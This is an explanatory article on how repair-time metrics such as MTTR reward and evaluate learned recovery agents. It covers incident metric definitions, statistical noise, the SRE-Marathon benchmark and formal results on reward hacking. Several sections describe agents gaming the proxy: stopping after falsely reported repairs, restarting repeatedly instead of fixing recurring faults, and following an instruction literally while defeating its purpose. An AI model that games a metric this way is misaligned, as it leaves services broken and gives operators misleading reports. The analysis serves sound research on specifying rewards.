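# Reward specification for learned recovery agents: how time-to-repair and other proxy metrics can be gamed or mislead

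## What a learned recovery agent is and how it is rewarded

A learned recovery agent is a program that decides how to respond when a computer system breaks, for example by restarting a service, rolling back an update, moving traffic to a spare machine or calling a human. Its choices come from training or from a language model, whereas older automatic repair follows rules that engineers write by hand and that are hard to maintain. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cluster of 100,000 AI processors has a failure every 15 to 18 minutes on average, and that Google's engineers had to write a new set of repair rules for every new type of machine.

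Training or evaluating a recovery agent requires a numerical score for its work. The operator's true objective is a service that works for its users, keeps its data and stays repaired, but this can't be measured directly. The score is therefore usually something the monitoring system already records, most often how long the repair took. Such a measurable stand-in is called a proxy reward. The best known is mean time to repair (MTTR), the total repair time divided by the number of incidents, where an incident is a period in which a service is degraded or down. An agent may improve its proxy score while the system gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

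### The vocabulary, on one broken server

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number for each, and adjusts its choices to increase the total. Its terms apply to repair with little change.

A *fault* is the underlying defect, such as a corrupted system file on a server. The agent rarely observes it directly. It sees symptoms, and it can get more information from a *test action*, which changes nothing on the machine. For example, it can ping the server to see whether it answers. A *repair action* tries to remove the fault. *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* (Shani and Meek, 2009) gives typical durations for common repair actions in a large data centre. Restarting a service takes 5 seconds, rebooting the machine about 10 minutes, and re-imaging it (wiping the disk and reinstalling everything) about 2 hours.

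The *state* is the information the choice may depend on. In slides from Microsoft, Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues give each machine a label such as healthy, on probation or rebooted once. A talk at the World's Fair conference (AI Engineer, 2026) describes a slightly richer state, which includes the failure category, the risk level and the number of retries so far. A *policy* maps each state to an action. In the Microsoft slides, for example, the policy sends any machine in the state "dead" to a first-tier operator.

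The *reward* is the number that follows each action. In repair it is nearly always a penalty; for example, a 10-minute reboot earns −10. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole incident. If the reboot fails and a re-image that earns −120 then works, the return is −130. Training aims at the highest expected return, so a well-trained agent will accept a small penalty for a test now to avoid a long and useless repair later. The simpler agent in the AI Engineer talk treats every incident as a single decision with a single outcome, so its reward and return are the same, and a later consequence counts only if somebody includes it in that outcome.

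### Repairing a network connection in the least time

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomic Network Repair* (2004), Littman, Ravi and colleagues described a program that restores a Windows computer's lost network connection. They call the underlying problem cost-sensitive fault remediation. The decision maker can run tests to narrow down the fault and try repairs, which either restore the system or fail. Each test and repair has a cost, and the aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost. In principle the cost could be anything, but in their experiments it was elapsed time.

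Their small example has two possible faults. In the table, 1 means a positive test or a successful repair, and 0 means a negative test or a failed repair.

| Action | Kind | Fault A (probability 0.25) | Fault B (probability 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnsLookup | test | 0, after 2,500 ms | 0, after 2,500 ms |
| DefaultGateway | test | 0, after 50 ms | 1, after 50 ms |
| PingIP | test | 0, after 50 ms | 1, after 250 ms |
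| RenewLease | repair | 1, after 2,500 ms | 0, after 1,000 ms |
| UseCachedIP | repair | 0, after 10,000 ms | 1, after 25,000 ms |
| FixIP | repair | 1, after 20,000 ms | 1, after 20,000 ms |

The program keeps track of a belief state $b$, the set of faults that are still possible. An action $a$ with outcome 0 or 1 shrinks that set to $b_0$ or $b_1$. The expected cost of taking $a$ and then continuing as cheaply as possible is

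$$Q(b,a)=\frac{\Pr(b_0)}{\Pr(b)}\big[c(b_0,a)+V(b_0)\big]+\frac{\Pr(b_1)}{\Pr(b)}\big[c(b_1,a)+V(b_1)\big]$$

where $c$ is the cost of the action itself and $V(b)$ is the lowest $Q$ available from $b$. One exception ends the recursion: after a repair action with outcome 1, the future cost is zero.

With the fault known, the rest is easy. The cheapest cure for A is RenewLease at 2,500 ms, and for B it is FixIP at 20,000 ms. DnsLookup is worthless here, since it gives the same answer either way. That leaves two useful tests, checking the default gateway (the device through which the computer reaches other networks) and pinging:

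- gateway first: 0.25 × (50 + 2,500) + 0.75 × (50 + 20,000) = 15,675 ms
- ping first: 0.25 × (50 + 2,500) + 0.75 × (250 + 20,000) = 15,825 ms

Both tests distinguish the faults perfectly and lead to the same repairs. They differ only in that a ping takes an extra 200 ms under fault B, which occurs three times in four, so pinging adds 150 ms on average. Without testing, renewing the lease first and using FixIP if that fails takes 16,375 ms on average, while going straight to FixIP takes 20,000 ms.

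A real machine has no such table, so the program had to build its own. Littman and colleagues wrote a second program, the "breaker", which injected one of seven configuration faults about every two minutes. The repair program treated each past episode as a possible fault when it planned. After 95 episodes, it had learned a sensible policy for choosing among twelve tests and three repairs. It tried the faster UseCachedIP before FixIP with two exceptions, which the researchers attributed to too little exploration.

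The recursion adds no further repair time once a repair is reported successful, so these results depend on the model's assumption that such reports are always correct. Suppose RenewLease also returned 1 under fault B, after its usual 1,000 ms, with the connection still dead. The planner would then correctly calculate that renewing the lease every time and stopping gives the shortest expected repair time, 0.25 × 2,500 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,375 ms. This is a reduction of more than 90 per cent, but three in four incidents would end with the connection still broken.

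The model also penalizes only time. If a repair restored this computer's connection but knocked out a neighbour's, the table would stay the same. Such assumptions do little harm for a single computer whose connection either works or doesn't. Littman and colleagues concluded from their live trial that some of the model's assumptions needed to be re-examined.

### From logged repairs to language models

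The network program learned on a test machine that was repeatedly broken and repaired. Few operators would allow that in a working data centre, so the next researchers, Zhu and Yuan (2007), used records of past repairs in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Automatic Error Recovery*. According to *Recovery command generation towards automatic recovery in ICT systems by Seq2Seq learning* (Ikeuchi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2020), this method derives an efficient policy from structured recovery histories that the machines themselves issue, so it needs no test rig.

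Shani and Meek used logs from an ordinary escalation policy, which tries a minor repair a few times, then a more drastic one, and finally calls a technician. From these logs they estimated a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the true state is hidden and the agent assigns a probability to each possible state. They then used the model to compute a policy with a lower cost. In a simulator with four kinds of error and four kinds of error message, the average cost of an incident fell from 221.6 to 141.5 units, against an optimum of 136.8. They put the overall improvement at 20 to 40 per cent. However, the logs came from the same simulator, so the figures show how the method performs when its assumptions hold.

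Some of those assumptions are more realistic than in 2004. The "watchdogs" that probe each machine sometimes report a broken one as healthy, and the model allows for this. But Shani and Meek assume that every logged session ends with a healthy machine, and that a repair can only remove errors, never add one. The model again measures cost in time. A re-image counts as two hours whatever was on the disk. Calling a technician counts as an estimated two weeks, as much as 168 re-images, so these numbers favor policies that put off calling a human.

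Luo (2011) acknowledges in *Cost-Based Automatic Recovery Policy in Data Centers* that the method depends heavily on its success signal, which requires an error detector that catches every error and exposes a failed repair when a new error soon follows. Microsoft's Autopilot system, which Luo takes as a starting point, puts a repaired server on probation and counts it as healthy only if no error appears within a set period. This modest safeguard builds some persistence into the definition of "repaired".

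By 2020 learned recovery was running in large commercial clouds. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* presents Narya, a service that predicts which host machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud are about to fail and learns which countermeasure works best. Over 15 months of operation, it reduced virtual machine interruptions by an average of 26 per cent compared with the fixed strategy it replaced. This metric counts interruptions, not repair time. *NENYA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent for Microsoft 365's databases that was trained on both failure rates and the cost of countermeasures.

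Ikeuchi and colleagues used no reward. They trained a translation model to turn system logs into the commands that human operators had typed in similar failures. On a small cloud installation, the model produced working commands in 109 of 121 test cases, and in the other 12 it produced well-formed commands for a different fault.

The language-model agents of the past two years combine this ability to read logs with the old objective. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, planned recovery from cyberattacks and reported recovery times up to 22 per cent shorter than those of much larger general models. Its successor, by Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, describes progress with six yes-or-no conditions: the attack is contained, its scope is known, the evidence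 is safe, the attacker is out, the system is hardened against a repeat, and services are back. Every action has a time cost, and the agent minimises

$$J(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} c(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which all six conditions hold. This is the 2004 objective with a longer definition of "repaired", and a better one, since a system that comes back unprotected doesn't qualify.

At each step the model proposes three actions, simulates three continuations of each up to full recovery, and takes the action with the lowest average recovery time. The same model also estimates whether the six conditions hold, and it does this well on labelled test data. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and is at most 1, exceeds 0.99 for the first four conditions and is about 0.95 for hardening and restoration. Those two bear most directly on whether the service works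 and stays repaired. The model is also prompted to assume that a condition can change from false to true but never back, which keeps Shani and Meek's assumption that repairs do no damage. If the agent restores a server from an infected backup, for example, the attacker still counts as evicted.

### Three uses of the same number

Repair time can be used as a training reward, as a test for choosing between agents, or as an instruction to an already trained agent, and each use has different dangers.

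Over thousands of episodes, a training reward shapes the policy by reinforcing whatever behavior raises it, including behavior that exploits errors in the reward, as with the falsified lease renewal above. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the behavior stays in the policy after training ends. Learning from old logs limits the range of tricks an agent can learn, but it can greatly overestimate the chance of success for actions that rarely appear in the logs. Wen and colleagues encountered this problem in the part of HardwareDx that predicts whether a machine will pass its next test after a given repair. They addressed it by considering only repairs that technicians had chosen often enough in similar situations.

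When a metric is used only to choose between agents, it affects which policy goes into service but not how each policy behaves. HardwareDx is a clear example. In a live comparison, Google tested the part of the model that learns from experts' labels of faulty components against the old rulebook on mean time to repair. Repair time fell by 18.3 per cent on machines with H100 processors and by 16.1 per cent on machines with Google's own TPU chips. Training had never rewarded short repairs, so gaming is an unlikely explanation, but the measurement could still be misleading. The H100 figure is based on 225 repair windows and has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, while the TPU figure is based on 2,567 windows and has a standard error of 2.6 points. The clock also stops when the machine returns to service, so the average doesn't show how long the repair lasts.

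Gao and colleagues' test is a starker example of one that misleads without any gaming. Their agent recovered up to 23 per cent faster than three general models from 2025, but the "time" in that comparison is a count. Each action adds one unit, an action that GPT-5.2 labels superfluous adds one more, and a plan that never reaches full recovery gets a penalty of 20. The score excludes the roughly 20 minutes of computing the agent needed to produce a five-action plan. The result is evidence of tighter plans, but it doesn't show whether an operator would be back online sooner. The researchers list more realistic timing as future work.

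Choosing between variants can also act as a form of training. A team that tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the shortest repair times is also optimising for repair time, only more slowly.

An operator gives an instruction to an agent that already has its abilities. Gao and colleagues prompt their model to make a false condition true while avoiding unnecessary disruption. A major advantage of such a prompt is that it is easy to change. The risk is specification gaming, in which the agent follows the instruction literally but defeats its purpose. A model with broad knowledge of computer systems may know ways to do this that training never rewarded. It may also give the instruction less weight than the operator expected.

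The planning step in the same system doesn't fit clearly into any of these categories. Gao and colleagues trained the model to imitate labelled answers, not to save time, but at run time the search picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. This makes it more likely to pick an action whose prediction is too optimistic. The effect is probably small with three candidates per step, but the researchers expect more complex networks to need larger searches, which have more chances to pick an action because of a mistaken prediction.

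## Mean time to repair: what it measures and what it leaves out

Training an agent on repair time, or comparing two agents by it, requires a definition of when an incident starts and ends. Organisations agree that MTTR is total repair time divided by the number of incidents, but they agree on little else. The R can stand for respond, recovery, repair or resolve, and each version measures the time between a different pair of events. Even "resolve" is defined differently in two vendors' guides, Rootly's *Incident metrics that matter* and Splunk's *What's MTTR*.

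Suppose an online shop's database fails at 10:00. Monitoring opens a ticket at 10:20, and an engineer starts work on it at 10:30. At 10:50 the engineer moves traffic to a spare database, so customers can buy again. By 11:30 the engineer has fixed and tested the original database, and the ticket closes at noon.

| Meaning of the R | Clock starts | Clock stops | This incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond (Splunk) | ticket opens | someone responds | 10 min |
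| Recovery (Rootly) | failure begins | users have the service back | 50 min |
| Repair (Rootly) | repair work begins | fix is in place and tested | 60 min |
| Resolve (Rootly) | failure begins | underlying issue is fixed | 90 min |
| Resolve (Splunk) | ticket opens | ticket closes | 100 min |

Any of these durations could go into a company's MTTR. If the clock starts when the ticket is opened, it leaves out the first 20 minutes, when the shop was down and nobody knew. Some teams track this period separately as time to detect, which O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines as the time from the start of the impact until an operator can see the incident. Both starting points are in common use, according to openstatus, a monitoring service.

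Even with a careful written definition, MTTR can change when repair speed hasn't. In GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, repair time runs from when customers felt the impact to when the company mitigated it. If nobody recorded when the impact began, the calculation starts from when somebody declared the incident. The figure could therefore rise just because staff recorded the true start more often. An incident also counts only once it has a resolution time, so an ongoing outage isn't included yet. GitLab's MTTR is a median over the past 30 days, not a mean.

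Mean time to repair comes from manufacturing, as Nash explains in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*. On a production line, the same part breaks repeatedly and takes about as long to fix each time, so the average predicts the next repair well. Software incidents have much less in common with one another.

### The case for fast recovery

There is nonetheless a strong argument for caring about repair time. Between 2001 and 2006, David Patterson and Armando Fox led a research programme that tried to make systems more available by speeding up recovery, where most earlier work had tried to make failures rarer. Their summary of the programme, *Recovery-Oriented Computing*, starts from the standard formula for steady-state availability, the long-run fraction of time that a system is up:

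$$A=\frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF}+\text{MTTR}}$$

MTTF is the mean time to failure, the average time a system runs before it breaks. When failures are rare, the fraction of time the system is down is close to MTTR/MTTF. A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair is down for almost 9 hours a year. Cutting the repair time to 6 minutes would reduce yearly downtime to about 53 minutes, and so would making failures ten times rarer.

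Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004), in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, concluded that MTTR should be the primary metric for reasoning about availability. One reason was that customers can time a repair, but measuring the MTTF of modern hardware takes many system-years of operation, so most customers have to trust the manufacturer's figure. They also cited research in which users perceived a site with short, frequent outages as more available than a site with long, rare ones, even when total downtime was the same.

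Candea and colleagues' technique, the microreboot, restarts one small component of a program instead of the whole. When monitoring reports a failure, a recovery manager restarts the smallest set of components that might be responsible. If the failure persists, it restarts progressively larger sets, each containing the last, until the failure stops or a human has to step in. The manager does not have to diagnose the bug. Candea and colleagues relied on earlier estimates that application failures and hardware faults caused 60 per cent of unplanned downtime in businesses, and that 80 per cent of those faults were transient and would go away after a reboot.

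Candea (2005), in *Crash-Only Software and Microreboot*, applied the design to a satellite ground station and an internet auction site. Without fixing any bugs, microreboots cured most of the failures that restarting the whole process would have cured. They were more than ten times faster and lost about a tenth as much work, and overall unavailability fell by a factor of 50. Restarting at the slightest sign of trouble, without diagnosis, improved availability even when many of the alarms were false, because an unnecessary restart did so little harm.

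That last finding matters for learned recovery agents because they will sometimes misjudge a fault. If every action an agent can take is quick and harmless, even a mediocre policy can keep the system highly available. Patterson and Fox made the same point about fault detectors built with machine learning. They also noted that a system cannot match the US telephone network's five minutes of downtime a year if humans must take part in every operational decision.

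But the restarts were harmless because of how the software was designed. A system suited to microreboots has to tolerate repeated restarts without losing or corrupting data, and Candea's design rules for such systems include strictly separating important data from the components that restart. An agent that restarts an ordinary database gets the same credit for speed without that protection. Candea also notes that microreboots cure only transient failures. Under the availability formula, a faster repair helps only if MTTF stays the same, which is doubtful when a restart replaces a lasting fix.

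### A falling average with rising downtime

A service might have ten 40-minute incidents in a 30-day month. The next month, it might have ten more 40-minute incidents and thirty that last one minute each.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Total downtime | 400 min | 430 min |
| MTTR | 40 min | 10.75 min |
| Median repair time | 40 min | 1 min |
| MTTF | 4,280 min | 1,069 min |
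| Availability | 99.07% | 99.00% |

MTTR has fallen by 73 per cent, although every old outage is as long as before and users have lost another 30 minutes. The availability formula gets this right, because MTTF has fallen by slightly more than MTTR. A dashboard that shows only MTTR gets it wrong, and one that shows the median, as GitLab's does, gets it even more wrong. (GitLab also counts the incidents that last over an hour, which helps.)

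MTTR can mislead even when nobody cheats. If an engineer finds and removes the cause of the thirty short outages, the service improves, but MTTR rises from 10.75 back to 40 minutes. A more sensitive alarm that starts recording one-minute interruptions would lower MTTR without changing the service.

MTTR divides total downtime by the number of incidents. For a fixed set of incidents, the policy with the lowest MTTR also has the least total downtime, so the metric ranks policies correctly. This holds in the network-repair program of Littman and colleagues, where each episode begins with exactly one broken connection. In a live system, the number of incidents depends partly on the agent's earlier actions, so the policy with the lowest MTTR may not have the least total downtime.

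Users also experience outages differently from the way MTTR counts them. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains this with the inspection paradox. An operator counts a ten-hour outage once, just like a one-minute outage, but far more customers run into the long one. If $X$ is the length of an outage, a customer who arrives at a random moment of downtime has to wait on average

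$$E_a[X]=\frac{E[X^2]}{2E[X]}=\frac{1}{2}\left(E[X]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{E[X]}\right)$$

MTTR leaves out the variance term. Brooker describes a service with a median outage of 30 minutes, where one outage in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. If outage lengths follow a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long right tail), MTTR is just over an hour, but Brooker puts the customers' average at around six hours. That is the full length of the outage a typical customer encounters. The formula gives the time left to wait when the customer arrives, which is half of that, about three hours.

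In the forty-incident month, by the same weighting, the average customer caught in an outage is in one that lasts 37.3 minutes, compared with an MTTR of 10.75 minutes. The thirty short outages have little effect on the weighted figure because they make up only 30 of the 430 minutes. Brooker also objects to trimmed averages, which discard the longest outages as outliers, because those outages dominate what customers experience.

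### How much of a change is noise

Long outages also make MTTR hard to estimate. The largest public collection of evidence on this is the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which Courtney Nash created to gather companies' published incident reports. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* describes the first findings, from more than 1,800 reports by almost 600 organisations. Companies declared 53 per cent of the incidents over within two hours, and the rest formed a long tail. In the talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) reports that the database had grown to almost 10,000 incidents and that the distribution of their durations had the same general shape.

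In 2021 Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, tested what such skewed data do to MTTR. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running.) The study used incident records from three anonymous companies, which contained 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents according to Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*. The test was a Monte Carlo simulation, meaning that it repeated a random experiment many times and counted the outcomes:

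1. Draw two random samples from one company's incidents, with between about 50 and 300 incidents in each.
2. Shorten every incident in one sample by 10 per cent, as if the company had bought a product that always works.
3. Compute the MTTR of both samples and subtract.

The subtraction should show an improvement, but in the results quoted by Benninghoff (2024) in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates*, MTTR moved in the wrong direction in 38 per cent of the simulations for company A, 40 per cent for company B and 20 per cent for company C, which had the most incidents. The chance of seeing a gain of at least 15 minutes was 49, 50 and 64 per cent respectively. These second figures are weaker evidence against MTTR than they seem. If company B's incidents follow a lognormal curve, a 10 per cent cut is roughly 15 minutes, and even a good estimator would show at least the true gain only about half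 the time. The wrong-direction figures are the more serious problem, because they mean that a manager at company A or B would often reject a product that worked.

Davidovič also ran the simulation with no improvement, and MTTR still often appeared to get much shorter or much longer. Nash's team repeated the 10 per cent experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and MTTR moved in the wrong direction about a third of the time. The results were much more reliable for one company with thousands of incidents, though MTTR sometimes moved in the wrong direction there too.

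Detecting a small improvement in repair time can take thousands of incidents. *Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025) simulated a lognormal distribution close to company B's, with a median of 70 minutes and one incident in twenty longer than nine hours. With 100 incidents before the change and 100 after, a statistical test detected a 10 per cent improvement in only 9 per cent of trials. With 1,000 in each group it did so in 47 per cent of trials, and with 4,000 in 96 per cent. A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect the 8,000 incidents for that last test. When repair times fell by half, however, 100 incidents in each group were enough to detect the change in 97 per cent of trials.

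These figures are somewhat optimistic for MTTR, because Benninghoff compared geometric means, which long outages distort less. Using the ordinary mean on the same distribution would require more than twice as many incidents. The geometric mean also has a drawback as a target, since halving a two-minute outage improves it as much as halving a ten-hour one.

All of this assumes that the tail isn't too heavy. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) works through a worse case, in which durations follow a power law, so that extreme outages are rare but never negligible. Its invented incidents all come from the same distribution, with a true mean of 15 minutes, though about 62 per cent of them last a single minute. With 25 incidents a month, the first year's chart still appears to show trends. MTTR is below 5 minutes for the first two months, rises to about 12 minutes in the third, falls steadily until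 the eighth and is much higher in the twelfth.

Sources disagree on which curve fits real incidents. Benninghoff considers the lognormal a close match, while the VOID's 2022 report found that it fitted only some organisations. Surfing Complexity suggests checking whether a few long incidents accounted for most of a year's downtime. If they did, a monthly MTTR depends mostly on whether one of them fell in that month.

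Noise affects comparisons of learned recovery agents much more when there are few incidents. In a simulator, an agent can train on as many incidents as it needs. Google's HardwareDx trial covered thousands of repairs on TPU machines, where similar hardware fails in similar ways, and the improvement was about six times its standard error. Davidovič allows for such cases, citing the hard-disk statistics of the storage company Backblaze. A company that compares two agents on its own outages over three months may have only 25 incidents for each. If it tries many variants and keeps the one with the lowest MTTR, it will probably choose one that did well by chance.

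### Severity and recurrence

Even a perfectly measured MTTR would treat a minute without payments the same as a minute without a rarely used report. Nash found no correlation between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents from company status pages, apart from tiny effects at two companies. One 116-hour incident at the video company Wistia was an update to some logs that nobody was very worried about. Companies assign the severity labels on their own status pages, and may do so inconsistently, so the true relationship could be stronger, but it would have to be much stronger before an operator could use duration in place of severity.

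MTTR also leaves out recurrence. If a memory leak brings a service down every six hours and a one-minute restart restores it, the service has four incidents a day and an MTTR of one minute. Four unrelated faults, each permanently fixed in one minute, would give the same figures for that day. MTTR doesn't capture data loss either, because it measures only time.

In a 2026 episode of Google's podcast on reliability engineering, the hosts and guests acknowledged that people still make decisions based on mean time to repair, despite these problems. The VOID recommends service level objectives instead, which set a limit on something users notice, such as the share of requests that fail. A benchmark from September 2026 makes it possible to compare repair time with such a measure for the same agents.

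### Repair time beside harm to users

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a live application while faults keep arriving. It uses three applications, with 11 to 41 services each, under constant simulated traffic. Each run injects about sixty faults in an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, then continues for half an hour without new ones. The faults come from a catalogue of 700 and include faulty code changes, wrong settings and network failures. About six are active at a time.

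The agent has to work out for itself that something has broken. Every two minutes it receives the full alert history and has 110 seconds to read logs, report incidents and act, for example by restarting a service, rolling back a version or submitting a patch. Most faults stay active for four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes them. A repair counts only if the agent makes it before the fault's scheduled removal and the symptom doesn't return before that time.

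In this benchmark, MTTR is the median time from the injection of a fault to its first verified repair, counting only repaired faults. An agent that fixes one fault in 200 seconds and ignores 59 others therefore has a better MTTR than an agent that fixes all 60 in 400 seconds each. The time limit also removes slow repairs from the data, since an agent that needed 15 minutes to fix a fault would usually have no repair time recorded for it. Tian and colleagues also report the share of all injected faults that were repaired, and the median means little without that figure.

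Harm to users has its own measure:

$$D=\int \min\{1,\,e(t)+\ell(t)\}\,q(t)\,dt$$

Here $e(t)$ is the fraction of requests that fail at time $t$, $\ell(t)$ is the fraction that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and $q(t)$ is the number of requests per second. $D$ is approximately the number of requests that failed or were slow. Tian and colleagues divide $D$ by its value in a run with the same schedule of faults in which no agent acted. A result above 100 per cent means users would have been better off without the agent.

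They tested ten methods, nine of them with two inexpensive language models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Runbook uses no model and follows a fixed table of rules. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and ReAct is a basic loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Keep-agent groups alerts by rule and asks a model for a repair plan. COCA and OpsMem are diagnosis methods with a simple repair step added, and ORBIT is an agent with a long-term memory.

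| Method | Model | Faults repaired | Median repair time | Degradation (no action = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 1.1% | 456 s | 131.7% |
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7% | 476 s | 92.1% |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 0.6% | 709 s | 86.9% |
| COCA | Kimi K2.5 | 2.3% | 786 s | 132.3% |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 0% | none | 92.8% |
| Runbook | none | 2.4% | 560 s | 111.0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3% | 411 s | 85.6% |
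| OpsMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | none | 77.4% |

Choosing an agent by MTTR can favour one that makes service worse for users. With Kimi K2.5, Codex had the shortest median repair time, but users suffered almost a third more degraded service than if nobody had acted. ReAct took over four minutes longer but left users 13 per cent better off than no action.

The repair times behind this contrast come from very few repairs. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults, or about four repairs across three runs. Codex's 456 seconds comes from about two repairs and ReAct's 709 seconds from one. When Tian and colleagues ran ReAct on two other fault schedules, its median was 593 seconds on one and 2,486 on the other. The second figure exceeds twelve minutes because the schedule can fall behind the clock when faults take long to deploy. The ReAct and Codex repairs with Kimi K2.5 are also doubtful,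 because the benchmark credited them for actions on a service other than the faulty one.

The degradation figures draw on the traffic of whole runs, so this shortage of repairs doesn't affect them, but they are noisy too. ORBIT never took a repair action with either model, yet its degradation was 92.8 per cent with Kimi K2.5 and 98.6 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. Differences of seven points can therefore arise without any intervention, partly because each comparison relies on a single no-action recording. The 45-point gap between Codex and ReAct is much larger than that, but the order reverses with GPT-5.6 Luna, where Codex is at 85.6 per cent and ReAct at 100.8, so the gap isn't a stable property of the two agents.

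OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna had the best degradation figure in the comparison, 77.4 per cent, but it repaired no faults and so has no MTTR. Some of that result may be luck. An action may also spare users some errors without removing the fault, and a repair time measured only to a verified fix would not reflect that benefit.

The low repair rates partly reflect how demanding the test was and the choice of cheap models. In shorter runs with only five faults, which stayed in place until the end unless repaired, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired half. Tian and colleagues caution that these runs also differed in several other ways.

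## When optimising a proxy harms the true objective

Tian and colleagues' runs show that repair time can be a poor measure of harm to users, but they don't show that training an agent to repair faster would make a service worse. Researchers have proposed two formal definitions of when optimising a proxy harms the true objective.

### A restart that has to be repeated

Suppose again that a memory leak brings a service down every six hours. The agent can now either restart the service in 2 minutes or replace the leaking component, a repair that takes 40 minutes and lasts 30 days.

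| | Restart | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|
| MTTR | 2 min | 40 min |
| Fault returns after | 6 hours | 30 days |
| Incidents in 30 days | 120 | 1 |
| Downtime in 30 days | 240 min | 40 min |
| Downtime per day | 8 min | 1.33 min |

MTTR favours the restart twentyfold, while downtime favours the fix sixfold.

The fix isn't always the better choice. If a repair takes $t$ minutes and the fault returns after a time $T$, the service loses $t/T$ of its time, so the restart wins when

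$$\frac{t_{\text{restart}}}{T_{\text{restart}}}<\frac{t_{\text{fix}}}{T_{\text{fix}}},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T_{\text{restart}}>\frac{2}{40}\times 30\text{ days}=36\text{ hours}$$

If a slower leak takes two days to bring the service down, restarts take up one minute a day, which is less time than the fix takes. The restart's MTTR is one-twentieth of the fix's in both cases, because MTTR doesn't depend on $T$.

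*Self-Healing Software Systems* (2025) describes a prototype that struggled with recurring bugs. As a remedy, the paper proposes an agent rewarded on recovery time, with a target of 25 per cent faster recovery from recurring issues. An agent could meet that target by restarting more quickly, without fixing any of the bugs.

A good engineer would often restart the service at once, then work on a lasting fix while it runs. MTTR gives an agent no reason to work on that fix, because the incident closes with the restart.

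### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. It is hackable if the policies under consideration include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

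where $J$ is the expected return. With MTTR as the proxy and downtime as the true cost, always fixing and always restarting are such a pair, so repair time is hackable here.

Their main theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities. On that set, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant (every policy earns the same) or the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. An agent can't learn anything from a constant proxy, and finding a proxy with exactly the right ranking is as hard as finding the true reward.

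The theorem is this strict because returns are linear in visit counts:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The reward sets the weight on each count, and the policy can change only the counts. For example, suppose an agent handles a single incident with one of three actions. The true costs are in invented units that combine downtime with lost data.

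| Action | Repair time | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 2 min | 10 |
| Roll back | 10 min | 12 |
| Re-image | 120 min | 200 |

Repair time ranks the three actions in the same order as true cost, but optimising it can still make the true cost worse. An agent that restarts 95 per cent of the time and re-images otherwise has a shorter average repair time than one that always rolls back (7.9 minutes against 10), but a higher true cost (19.5 against 12). Ruling out every such mixture would require the gaps in true cost between actions to be proportional to the gaps in time. Here, restarting and rolling back differ by 2 in cost and 8 minutes in time, while rolling back and re-imaging differ by 188 in cost and 110 minutes in time.

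Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference between a proxy reward and the true reward as an angle. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. At any other angle, some change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

Limiting the agent to sensible policies doesn't necessarily help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for policies close to the optimum, and for policies that strongly prefer one action in each state, like the 95 per cent mixture. This is because both sets leave room to adjust every probability slightly in any direction.

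However, for any true reward and any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts, some proxy is unhackable and neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of them is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

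Some recovery agents choose from a short list of responses. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a policy that matches each class of failure to a response such as a retry, a substitution or escalation, within a fixed budget. Such a fixed table allows only finitely many policies, so the theorem doesn't rule out a safe proxy. The operator still has to check that the chosen proxy is safe, because MTTR can be unsafe even when the only options are the restart and the fix.

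The theorem also covers only rewards assigned to individual states and actions. Repair time qualifies if each incident is a separate episode. A month's MTTR is total repair time divided by the number of incidents, and the agent can influence that number, so the theorem doesn't cover MTTR even though the definition still applies to it.
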